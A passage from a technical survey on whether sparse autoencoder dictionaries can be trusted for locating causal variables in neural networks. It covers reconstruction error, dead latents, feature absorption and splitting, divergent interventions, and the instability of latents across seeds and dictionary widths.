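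They tested the method on GPT-2, fine-tuned on questions about 1,000 invented people and six relations. To change the relation, they multiplied the decoder direction of another named latent by a chosen strength and added it to the activation. For example, the model normally answered "24, March, 1964" when asked for one person's birth date. After they strengthened the latent for universities, it gave that person's correct university, "Wesleyan University". At layer 6, this worked 54 per cent of the time at a strength of 1, 85 per cent at 2, and 23 per cent at 10. When a change failed, the model usually still gave an answer of the right type, such as the wrong university.

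Every part of the loss contributed. Without the penalty on correlations, the named latents still identified the relation in 69 per cent of questions with unfamiliar wording, but the interventions succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. A latent can therefore match its label well and still have almost no control over the answer.

AlignSAE's loss has no term that measures the model's output after an intervention. Its training therefore gives the search less opportunity than DAS does to build a direction that happens to produce the right answer, so the intervention is a real test of the latents. This test differs from an interchange intervention because the researcher, rather than a source input, sets the strength, and because the latent for the original relation is left on.

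Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the match between latents and concepts comes from the training objective and need not reflect how the model organizes the information, which is the most important limit for causal variable localization. Finding a single latent for "university" in this dictionary is not evidence that GPT-2 has a single direction for it, because the training labels required that latent to exist. They also note that they tested only GPT-2, with synthetic questions built from templates and a small set of relations.

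Other researchers have also added labels. Drechsel and Herbold describe SCAR, which supervises one designated latent, and Guided SAEs, which encourage chosen concepts to concentrate in a few latents. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) specifies in advance which concepts are present and trains only a decoder. The more the labels determine the dictionary, the less the result depends on patterns found without them, which were the main reason for restricting the search to a dictionary.

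#### Directions learned among the latents

A different approach leaves the dictionary unchanged and learns a direction in the space of its coefficients. Labroo and colleagues did this to check two automatic graders of spoken English for bias. They trained a linear classifier to recognize an attribute, such as a speaker's first language, from the latents. The classifier gives one weight per latent, forming a vector $d_z$. They then decoded it into a direction in the original activation space:

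$$d_h = \frac{W_{\text{dec}}\,d_z}{\|W_{\text{dec}}\,d_z\|}$$

The cosine distance between this direction and the gradient of the predicted score measures whether the attribute influenced the grade. A value of 1 means no influence, and a value below 1 means that more of the attribute raises the score.

Using latents made attributes easier to recognize but often reduced the measured influence. In a 20-dimensional layer of a text-based grader, a direction learned from the activations gave a value of 0.52 for Dutch speakers, which indicates a strong influence. The direction learned from latents gave 0.92, which indicates a weaker one. In a 2,048-dimensional layer of a second grader, which also uses the audio, both methods gave 0.96.

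Labroo and colleagues attribute the loss to the dictionary. A decoded direction can contain only what the decoder can output, and training for reconstruction does not specifically preserve the directions that affect the grade. An auditor who relied on the latents would have concluded that this first language barely affected the text-based grader's scores. Labroo and colleagues suggest training a dictionary that also preserves the grader's score.

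Such a direction is also a learned mixture of latents, which weakens the protection of swapping whole latents. The risk is smaller than with DAS, because the classifier is trained to recognize the attribute, not on the effects of interventions. The risk is larger in *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that generate images. *CASL* keeps the encoder of a trained dictionary but learns a new linear map from its latents to a change in the activation, adjusting the map until the edited image shows the desired concept, such as a smile. The dictionary then determines only what the latents respond to. The map can learn whatever direction produces the smile, so a successful edit does not show that the model itself connects those latents to smiling.

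## Checking what the dictionary leaves out

A mask can select a variable only if the dictionary has latents for it. If a search over latents finds no country variable, the model may lack one, or the dictionary may have left it in the error term, never learned a latent for it, or learned a latent that stays off when it should fire. Researchers can check for these gaps in the dictionary before drawing conclusions about the model.

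### Information left in the error term

Researchers usually report reconstruction error as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). It divides the squared error by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

Directions with more variance count for more in the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values at certain tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that these massive activations can put 70 to 99.9 per cent of a middle layer's variance along the first principal component. A dictionary that reconstructs this one direction well has a low FVU even if it reconstructs all the others badly.

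If $w_1$ is the first component's share of the variance, the error splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{first}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan trained a dictionary that explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance. Nearly 99.9 per cent of the total lay along the first component, and the dictionary left 33 per cent of the remaining variance unexplained. Massive activations depend little on the input, so a variable such as the country would most likely lie in that remainder.

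Researchers should therefore also report the error outside the first component. Delisle and Tan reduce that error by removing the component before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. The error fell by 33.9 per cent for Qwen, but by only 0.8 to 4.9 per cent for the other models they tested. Leaving out the first token of each text is simpler but less reliable. It lowered the first component's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7 per cent in Qwen.

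Two equally sparse dictionaries with the same reconstruction error can also lose different information. Deshpande (2026) proves this in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* with two inputs, whose activations could be (1, 0) and (0, 1). One dictionary reconstructs them as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and the other as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both use one active latent per input and have a total squared error of 0.25. But the first dictionary distorts what a regularized linear probe can predict from the first coordinate, while the second dictionary does so for the second coordinate. If one coordinate carried the country and the other the continent, we could not choose between the dictionaries using only error and sparsity.

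The error term also has structure. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map that predicts a dictionary's error from the original activation. Across dictionaries for Gemma 2, the map explained 15 to 72 per cent of the error's variance. The map could not have predicted random noise, so the dictionaries were probably missing whole linear subspaces.

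A larger dictionary recovers some of what is missing, but Engels and colleagues found that larger and smaller dictionaries mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly. In the middle layers, the part of the error that the linear map could not predict stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed sparsity. Both the predictable and unpredictable parts raised the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size. A better algorithm for choosing the coefficients lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but hardly changed the unpredictable part.

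Training the dictionary on text from the task's domain may help more. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares dictionaries trained on clinical text with the general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B. The clinical dictionaries left a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable, which suggests that they learned directions the general ones missed. However, latents learned from a narrow range of text are less certain to describe patterns found outside the task.

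### Running the task without a swap

The most direct check is to run the task on the dictionary's unedited reconstructions, the same baseline that shows the damage from discarding the error term. Researchers should score each attribute separately, as Chaudhary and Geiger did for the countries and continents of cities. They need this run even if their search keeps the error term, because keeping it would hide what the dictionary leaves out.

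Average scores on ordinary text are a poor substitute for testing a dictionary on the task being studied, because they can favour the dictionary that does worse on that task. Deshpande trained dictionaries for GPT-2 small with an extra loss that preserves what linear probes can predict, and paired each with an ordinary dictionary. In all three pairs, the new dictionary distorted the probes' predictions about 11 per cent less. It also kept the model's predictions on ordinary text slightly closer to the original. Deshpande then tested indirect object identification, which the original model gets right 99.66 per cent of the time. The model was 0.88 to 2.39 percentage points less accurate with the new dictionaries' reconstructions than with those from the ordinary dictionaries.

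A good result can also mislead in a late layer, where the information may already have moved to other tokens and the model can answer correctly no matter what the dictionary loses. Replacing the activation with its average over many inputs shows whether the task depends on that site at all.

A researcher can test whether the error term holds a particular variable by replacing it with the error term from another input. In the three-coordinate example, the activation for Paris is (3.0, 0, 1.0) and its reconstruction is (2.8, 0, 0). Suppose the activation for Tokyo is (0, 2.5, −1.0) and its reconstruction is (0, 2.4, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 0.1, −1.0). Adding Tokyo's error to the reconstruction for Paris gives (2.8, 0.1, −1.0), and the model answers "France" and "Asia". Searching over masks on the latents could not have found the continent, even though the model stores it at this site.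 In a real model the error term has thousands of coordinates, so a successful swap shows only that the variable is somewhere among them.

### Dead latents

A dead latent has a coefficient of zero on both the base and the source, so swapping it does nothing and cannot by itself produce a false result. But dead latents leave fewer latents to represent real concepts. If 70 per cent of 32,000 latents die, only 9,600 are left, and some of those may each have to cover several concepts.

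Latents stay dead because training adjusts a latent's encoder only when the latent fires. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, explain why many latents never fire in the first place. Let $w_i$ be the encoder direction of latent $i$ and $\mu$ the mean activation. At the start of training, when the biases are zero, the latent's value before the ReLU is

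$$w_i\cdot x = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu)$$

The first term is the same for every input. If the mean is large compared with the variation around it, a latent that points away from the mean has a negative value on every input, so the ReLU sets it to zero. In a TopK autoencoder, a latent with a positive value can also die if it never ranks among the $K$ largest.

Simon and colleagues measure the problem with $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each coordinate. The expected share of latents that start with a negative value on every input is

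$$P = \Phi(-C/\gamma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 activations. For $\gamma = 1$ this is about one latent in 100,000, and for $\gamma = 15$ it is 39 per cent. Competition in a TopK autoencoder makes matters worse. With 64 active latents out of 8,192, the dead share at the start approaches 99.2 per cent as $\gamma$ grows.

With identical settings, almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72 per cent died on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure. Subtracting the mean from AlphaFold3's activations before training cut the share of latents dead at the start from 98 per cent to under 5 per cent. A more common remedy is an auxiliary loss, which trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. Simon and colleagues found that this loss speeds up the recovery of latents that rank too low, but not of those whose values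 are always negative.

For every language model in their study, Simon and colleagues could train a dictionary with no dead latents at a middle layer. Dead latents are therefore mostly avoidable there, although the training method and the site still matter:

- *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trains dictionaries on text embeddings for medical search. In one configuration, an auxiliary loss cut the dead share from 29 to 0.4 per cent.
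- Deshpande's JumpReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 small had dead shares of up to 54 per cent, on a model where other designs lose almost none.
- *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test on synthetic data, found that dead latents persisted despite an auxiliary loss when only about 15 latents were active at a time. These latents did fire occasionally, but too rarely for the usual count to register.
- *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) found more dead latents in Llama-3.1-8B where activations vary along fewer directions. This was the case for all the attention outputs and the last two MLP outputs, which is another reason to search the residual stream.

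### Concepts too rare to get a latent

A dictionary without dead latents can still lack a latent that a researcher needs. Training lowers the average error, so a latent's benefit depends on how often its concept occurs as well as on how much of the activation it explains. Suppose a concept adds a squared length of 4 to one activation in 10,000. A perfect latent for it lowers the average squared error by 0.0004. A perfect latent for a concept that adds only 1, but to one activation in 100, lowers the error by 0.01, which is 25 times as much. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, training will favour the more common concept.

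Engels and colleagues cite earlier work on cities, chemical elements, animals and foods, which found that the chance of a dictionary learning a concept depended predictably on how often the concept occurred. A search for the country variable may therefore succeed for France and fail for Bhutan, even if the model stores both countries in the same way.

In a real model, nobody has a complete list of the features a dictionary should find. So Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from known features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them to make each activation. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on these activations, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, so that the dictionary had the right size and sparsity. Finally, they measured how many of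 the true directions had a close match among the decoder directions.

In the more realistic version of the test, some features occurred in about one in 16 activations and others in fewer than one in 300,000.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | about 71% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | about 71% | 7–9% |

BatchTopK limits the average number of active latents over a batch instead of fixing it for each input, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. All four designs recovered almost only the most frequent features. If the recovered features were exactly the most frequent ones, the frequency cutoff would be about one activation in 1,100 for TopK and one in 35 for the others. Explained variance was nearly the same in every case, so it could not be used to detect this difference.

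When Korznikov and colleagues made all the features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, so its failures in the first test came from the rarity of some features. The other three designs still recovered almost nothing (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200), so rarity cannot be their only problem. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that these designs' looser limits on sparsity allow more alternative solutions during training.

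These percentages do not carry over directly to language models, because real features are neither random nor independent, and nobody knows how many share each dimension. In the same paper, dictionaries with partly random, frozen weights scored close to trained ones on real activations. This also suggests that a good standard score is not enough to show that a dictionary has found the right features.

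A researcher can look for this gap by comparing interchange accuracy for common and rare values of the variable. If accuracy is lower for rare values with the latents but not with DAS, the dictionary is the likely cause, although DAS might also have learned a direction the model does not use. Training the dictionary on text that mentions the rare values more often should help.

In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on text that the model itself had generated. In five of seven models, a smaller share of these dictionaries' latents fired frequently on random token sequences than in dictionaries trained on web text. However, dictionaries trained on generated text from different random starts agreed with each other no better than those trained on web text. Generated text also does little to help dictionaries cover rare concepts, since a model seldom writes about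 them unprompted.

### Latents that point the right way but do not fire

Researchers often check whether a dictionary includes a concept by comparing the concept's direction with the decoder directions. This comparison doesn't test whether a matching latent fires when the concept is present. The encoder determines that, so a latent can have exactly the right decoder direction and still stay off.

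Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested for this in a small network that squeezes 32 known features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained two TopK dictionaries of 128 latents on the network's activations, a good one with 4 active latents and a deliberately degraded one with 13. Bal matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the most similar decoder direction, ignoring its sign. For each match, Bal then gave the network inputs containing only that feature and set the latent to zero. Zeroing the latent changed nothing if it had never fired on those inputs, and Bal called such matches causally inert.

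In the good dictionary, 2 of the 22 matches (9 per cent) were inert, although their cosine similarities exceeded 0.9999. In the degraded dictionary, 17 of 22 (77 per cent) were inert. The paper's abstract describes the 77 per cent as features that had passed the usual similarity threshold of 0.90. But the figure covers every best match, whatever its similarity, and dictionaries with these settings had a match above 0.90 for only about 11 per cent of the features. Bal later repeated the audit with newly trained dictionaries, counting only matches above 0.90, and found that 3 of 18 (17 per cent) were inert in the degraded dictionary and again 2 of 22 in the good one. The 17 per cent is the fairer estimate, though it comes from one small dictionary.

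Better training would not have prevented the failures in the good dictionary. The network had stored pairs of features in opposite directions along a shared axis, and the dictionary had learned one latent per axis. A latent's coefficient cannot be negative, so it fires for one feature of the pair and never for the other. In the degraded dictionary, Bal also found latents that stayed off because they did not rank among the 13 largest.

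This can make a causal search fail. Suppose the base contains one feature of such a pair and the source contains the other. Swapping the latent removes the first feature but does not add the second, so the output may not change as predicted. DAS can move the activation either way along the same axis, so it would find the variable. Bal confirmed that the direction works both ways by forcing the latent to a negative value, which it never takes by itself. This switched on the second feature with little effect on the others.

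The check takes little compute. A researcher encodes inputs that contain the concept and counts how often the matched latent fires, keeping track of the sign of the match. Bal ran this check on a published dictionary for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts and a lower similarity threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match, and one of those seven latents never fired. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often this happens in real models.

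### When a gap produces a spurious finding

If the dictionary lacks the right latent, a search may return the nearest substitute instead of failing. In Bal's test on GPT-2, one latent was the best match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Its similarity to them ranged from 0.30 to 0.70, so it probably did not represent any of them specifically.

An interchange intervention can lead to the same mistake. Suppose a dictionary has no latent for Bhutan but has one for places in the Himalayas. Swapping that latent might be enough to make the model answer "Bhutan", and the error would go unnoticed if the test set included no other Himalayan country. Adding cities in Nepal would expose it, because swapping the same latent would then also have to produce the answer "Nepal".

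Training can also split one signal among several latents that have no separate role. Delisle and Tan found this along the first principal component. A TopK autoencoder doesn't penalize large coefficients, so several latents can each write part of that component while the rest of what they write cancels out. This resembles the dictionary with two diagonal latents, and it limits the earlier argument that sparsity discourages such pairs. That argument holds only if training penalizes large coefficients or limits the number of active latents tightly enough to discourage extra ones.

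Switching off one of these latents breaks the cancellation and can badly disrupt the model. Delisle and Tan ranked latents in five models by how much damage this did. On average, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a dictionary trained from a different random start. For GPT-2, adding a small penalty on coefficient size raised the share with a counterpart from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, with almost no change in reconstruction. Without such a penalty, a researcher who selects latents by their effect on the output may select fragments of a massive activation. Swaps carry the same risk if the fragments' coefficients differ between the base and the source.

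### Activations that no natural input produces

A swap may also succeed because it creates an activation that doesn't normally occur in the model. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call an activation divergent if it lies outside the range that natural inputs of the intended class produce. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem for every swap of coordinates.

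In measurements of divergence, three methods each moved activations farther from the natural distribution than ordinary sampling would explain: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping with Boundless DAS. The autoencoder's reconstruction caused divergence even without a swap. A search that discards the autoencoder's error term therefore starts from unnatural activations, while in a search that keeps it, only the swapped latents cause divergence.

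Divergence is often harmless. The unnatural part may not affect later layers, or those layers may respond only to a coordinate's sign, so that an unusual combination of values has the same effect as a familiar one. Divergence is harmful when it activates a dormant pathway.

Grant and colleagues show how this happens in a small network that recognizes class A. One of its hidden units computes $h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4$ and outputs zero if the result is negative. Natural inputs of class A give (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B give (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit outputs zero for all four. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit now outputs 0.5. The network then outputs "A" as predicted, but only because of a unit that it never uses to recognize class A in natural inputs.

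The damage may also stay hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and an extra context signal to the network. After the same intervention, a signal above 0.75 makes the network answer "C", but on natural inputs no signal below 1 does. Tests with only weak signals would miss this side effect.

Whether a divergence matters depends on the researcher's conclusion. Researchers may accept a dormant pathway if they only want to control the output, but they cannot accept one if they claim that the model stores its country variable in certain latents.

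To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a loss that pulls each swapped activation towards the average of natural activations with the same values of the variables. With Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, a small weight on this loss reduced divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. In a synthetic task, searches with less divergence tended to do better on classes they had not been trained on.

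The method needs natural examples of the combination that the swap creates, and there are none for a swap that changes a city's country to Japan but leaves its continent as Europe. Grant and colleagues also warn that staying close to natural activations lowers the risk of activating a dormant pathway but does not rule it out.

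## Checking how the dictionary divides a concept

A dictionary with a small error and no dead latents can still mislead a search if it divides concepts differently from the model. Researchers can recognize the main kinds of faulty division by the pattern of failures each produces in the results.

### One concept over several latents

In feature splitting, several latents each cover part of one concept's cases. Suppose a dictionary has no single latent for France, but has one that fires on large French cities and another that fires on French towns. Two more latents divide Japan in the same way. Each latent raises the logit of its country by 3 when it fires. The output score is the logit of "Japan" minus the logit of "France", so it is −3 for any French place and 3 for any Japanese place. Successfully swapping a French place with a Japanese one must therefore raise the score by 6.

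The swap has to turn one latent off and another on, and which two depends on the sizes of both places. The table gives the rise in the score for each kind of French base and Japanese source.

| Latents swapped | City to city | City to town | Town to city | Town to town | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French cities | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| French towns | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Japanese cities | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
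| Japanese towns | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Both city latents | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| All four | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Swapping one latent produces at best a tie between the two answers. Each of the four latents has a quarter of the full effect on average, so a rule that keeps only latents with at least half the full effect rejects them all, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the dictionary has no country variable. Mask selection can find all four, but if the training pairs include only large cities, the two city latents are enough to fit them, and the resulting mask fails on towns.

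Listing the four latents as separate findings is the opposite mistake, because it suggests four variables when the swaps support only one. The number of latents is also weak evidence about the model, since a wider dictionary might divide France by region as well.

A researcher therefore has to choose between looking for a single latent and looking for a set. A single latent is easy to name and to test again on other tasks, but the dictionary may not have one that covers the variable. A set can cover it, but specifying four latents out of 16,384 takes about 51 bits, compared with 14 for one, and a large enough set amounts to swapping the whole reconstruction, which changes everything about the city. The researcher can add latents one at a time and report both the Cause and Iso scores at each step. The useful set ends where further latents lower Iso or stop raising Cause.

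In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simple split in a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B. One latent fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on those starting with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they added latents one by one to a linear classifier and tracked its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of detected cases that are correct) with recall (the share of correct cases that are detected). For the letter L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01. For N, every latent after the first added less than 0.01. They regard splits like this as fairly harmless because both latents are easy to identify.

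In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) match sets of latents to concepts automatically. Their procedure picks the latent whose firing best fits the concept's labels, removes the cases it covers, and picks another to fit the rest. It stops when another latent would not improve F1. If half of the French places in the example are large cities, the first latent, for large cities, has perfect precision, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Adding the latent for towns raises F1 to 1.

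In tests on image models, sets of latents matched human annotations better than single latents did. A larger dictionary offers more chances of an accidental match, so the procedure subtracts the score of an untrained dictionary. The tests also used pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped, to check whether the matched latents switched on or off accordingly. Larger dictionaries tended to match the annotations better but respond less reliably to these changes. In a language model, such matching can only propose sets of latents to test with interchange interventions.

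### A general latent with exceptions

In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire where a more specific latent has taken over its role. Chanin and colleagues discovered it by asking Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words. In one dictionary for layer 3, latent 6510 detects tokens that start with "S" with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the model can spell that word. Instead, latent 1085 fires, as it does on other forms of "short".

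The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction a probe uses to recognize an initial "S", about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Zeroing it affected the model's answer far more than zeroing any other latent. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the part of its direction that lies along the probe direction. The word's own latent had therefore taken over the information about its first letter.

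Training for sparsity encourages this. Let $f_1$ stand for "starts with S" and $f_2$ for "short", at right angles and each of length 1. Let the first latent write $f_1$ and the second write $f_2+\delta f_1$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). If the first latent's coefficient on "short" drops to $1-\delta$, the reconstruction is still perfect:

$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + 1\cdot(f_2+\delta f_1) = f_1+f_2$$

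The coefficients add up to $2-\delta$, so a penalty on their size is lowest at full absorption. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. The dictionary learned one clean latent for each feature when the features occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only together with a more common one, the rarer feature's latent absorbed the common feature. If the strength of the common feature varied, the common feature's own latent sometimes still fired when both were present, but weakly, with a coefficient such as 0.22 instead of 1.

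In a search for the country variable, a France latent might fire for Lyon and Marseille but not for Paris, because a separate Paris latent also encodes "France". Every text that activates the France latent would be about France, so a researcher would label it "France", although it means "France, except Paris". Swapping the France and Japan latents between Lyon and Osaka works. When Paris is the base, the France latent is already off, and the Paris latent still encodes "France" after the swap. When Paris is the source and Osaka is the base, the swap removes Japan without adding France. Adding the Paris latent to the mask fixes the country, but it probably also changes the continent and the language.

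The sign of absorption is that particular items fail whatever the researcher pairs them with. Unlike a missing latent, absorption can affect values common enough to have their own latents. When Chanin and colleagues edited first letters by turning one letter's latent off and another's on, some tokens changed completely and others not at all. Absorption would produce this pattern, but they did not test whether it was the cause.

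"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every dictionary examined, including hundreds of published ones, and the rate rose with width and sparsity. The reported rates are probably too low, because a case counts only if all the main latents are inactive and one other latent clearly dominates. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has already moved the first-letter information to another token.

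In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such exceptions without choosing concepts beforehand. They gave a language model texts that activate a latent, had it write similar ones, and counted how often the latent fired on them. In a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, 82 of 1,347 easily interpreted latents (6 per cent) fired on at most half of the new texts. Poor imitation does not explain these failures, since human judges called 79 per cent of the texts that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of texts that did activate it. On average, latents in wider dictionaries fired on a smaller share of the new texts. Tian and colleagues had to exclude most latents as too rare or too dependent on long contexts, so the 6 per cent figure may not be typical of the whole dictionary.

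Researchers can look for these exceptions before running a swap. They can train a probe for the variable and list the inputs where the probe detects it but the selected latents do not fire. They can then zero the other active latents on those inputs, one at a time, to find the one that replaces the selected latents.

Nested (Matryoshka) dictionaries address the cause of absorption. Their smallest part must reconstruct activations without the more specific latents in the rest of the dictionary. Suppose the smallest part contains the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for "short". At absorption $\delta$, it reconstructs "short" as $(1-\delta)f_1$, which adds $\delta^2$ to its squared error. If this reconstruction and the full dictionary's have equal weight, training minimizes $\delta^2-\lambda\delta$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. The best $\delta$ is then $\lambda/2$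 instead of 1, so a small penalty leaves little absorption. This protects a general concept only if its latent is in a smaller part than the latents for the specific concepts. Nested dictionaries also did worse than TopK in the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues.

### Latents that another run does not have

A dictionary's latents also depend on the random seed that sets its initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in this seed. They matched latents between the two dictionaries twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. For an MLP in Pythia 160M, 42 per cent of 32,768 latents were shared, and for one in Llama 3 8B, about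 30 per cent of 131,000. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's latents appeared in no other run.

The overlap between runs fell when dictionaries had more latents or more of them were active at once, and it rose with longer training. Dictionaries with a ReLU and a penalty on coefficient size agreed better than TopK dictionaries, even at the same sparsity. Many of the latents that appeared in only one run had clear interpretations, so a convincing label is not evidence that a latent will appear in another run.

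The amount of training text also matters. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens, using the same standard for a match. For a BatchTopK dictionary, 2 per cent of latents matched after 5 million tokens and 29 per cent after 50 million, although the reconstructions were already close to the reference's. In two of the three example pairs the paper lists, the latents have the same index in both dictionaries. This suggests the dictionaries started from the same random weights, so independent runs might agree even less.

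Suppose a search finds that latent 4,217 carries the country variable, but a second dictionary trained on the same model has no matching latent. The intervention result still holds, because moving the model's activations along that latent's direction did produce the predicted answers. But the researcher has lost a reason to believe that the latent is a unit of the model.

The second dictionary may still be able to make the same change. Suppose latent 4,217 writes along (1, 0), and the second dictionary has latents that write along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Each has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with latent 4,217, so neither counts as a match. But if both coefficients rise by 0.83, the second coordinates cancel and the activation moves by about (1, 0). The researcher should repeat the whole search in the second dictionary and compare the two selected sets on the same held-out swaps. If both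 sets succeed and move the activations in similar ways, the finding is about a region of activation space rather than latent 4,217. If the second search fails, the first may have depended on a direction that only one run produced.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that training runs often divide the same region differently. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other runs. This figure is higher than Paulo and Belrose's, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. Most latents recurred in nearly every run. A smaller group recurred in almost none, but together the latents in this group spanned much the same subspace in each run.

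These unstable latents also fired less often, on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, and many responded to fragments of words. Removing a given number of stable latents damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. An unstable latent with a large effect in a causal search is therefore unusual and worth rechecking.

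#### Wider dictionaries

Changing a dictionary's width can alter its latents more deeply than changing its seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, by moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some of these latents improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, which means they carried information it had been missing. Others could replace latents it already had, and were often more specific versions of them.

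Larger dictionaries split some latents of smaller ones, but they also contain latents that resemble several of the smaller dictionary's latents at once, as a "blue square" latent resembles both "blue" and "square". To take such combinations apart, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time. The parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, so many latents are not just sums of simpler ones. No dictionary width gave a complete list of indivisible units, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths.

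A variable that a causal search finds at only one dictionary width is a warning sign. If a wider dictionary splits the concept into several latents, the search should need more latents to produce the same effect. If the wider dictionary's latents combine the concept with others, the search may be unable to change the variable alone, however many latents it selects.

#### What stability methods achieve

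Changes to training can make different runs learn more similar dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates and used those that recurred most often to initialize a new dictionary. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary and had more reproducible latents. Brzozowski and Chung, whose aligned training also makes runs more alike, warn that the reported stability of another design, archetypal sparse autoencoders, comes from giving every run the same starting points. Paulo and Belrose mention a similar problem with published dictionaries. The Gemma Scope team told them that it had used one seed for its whole collection, so agreement within that collection may overstate the agreement between independent runs.

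Agreement between dictionaries does not prove that a latent is a unit of the model either. Absorption lowers the training loss, so training favors it in every run. Two stable dictionaries could both have a France latent that does not activate on Paris.

The dictionary's design can also change what a latent appears to do. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines latents that fire on a single word, which are easy to match between dictionaries. Removing one usually made the model less likely to predict that word, but on the same base model, the drop lasted with some dictionary families and not others. With the Llama Scope family, the word returned to within a factor of two of its former rank 96 to 98 per cent of the time. A claim that the model needs a latent may therefore hold only for one way of training dictionaries, which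 is a reason to include a second family in the repetition.

### Mixed and overlapping latents

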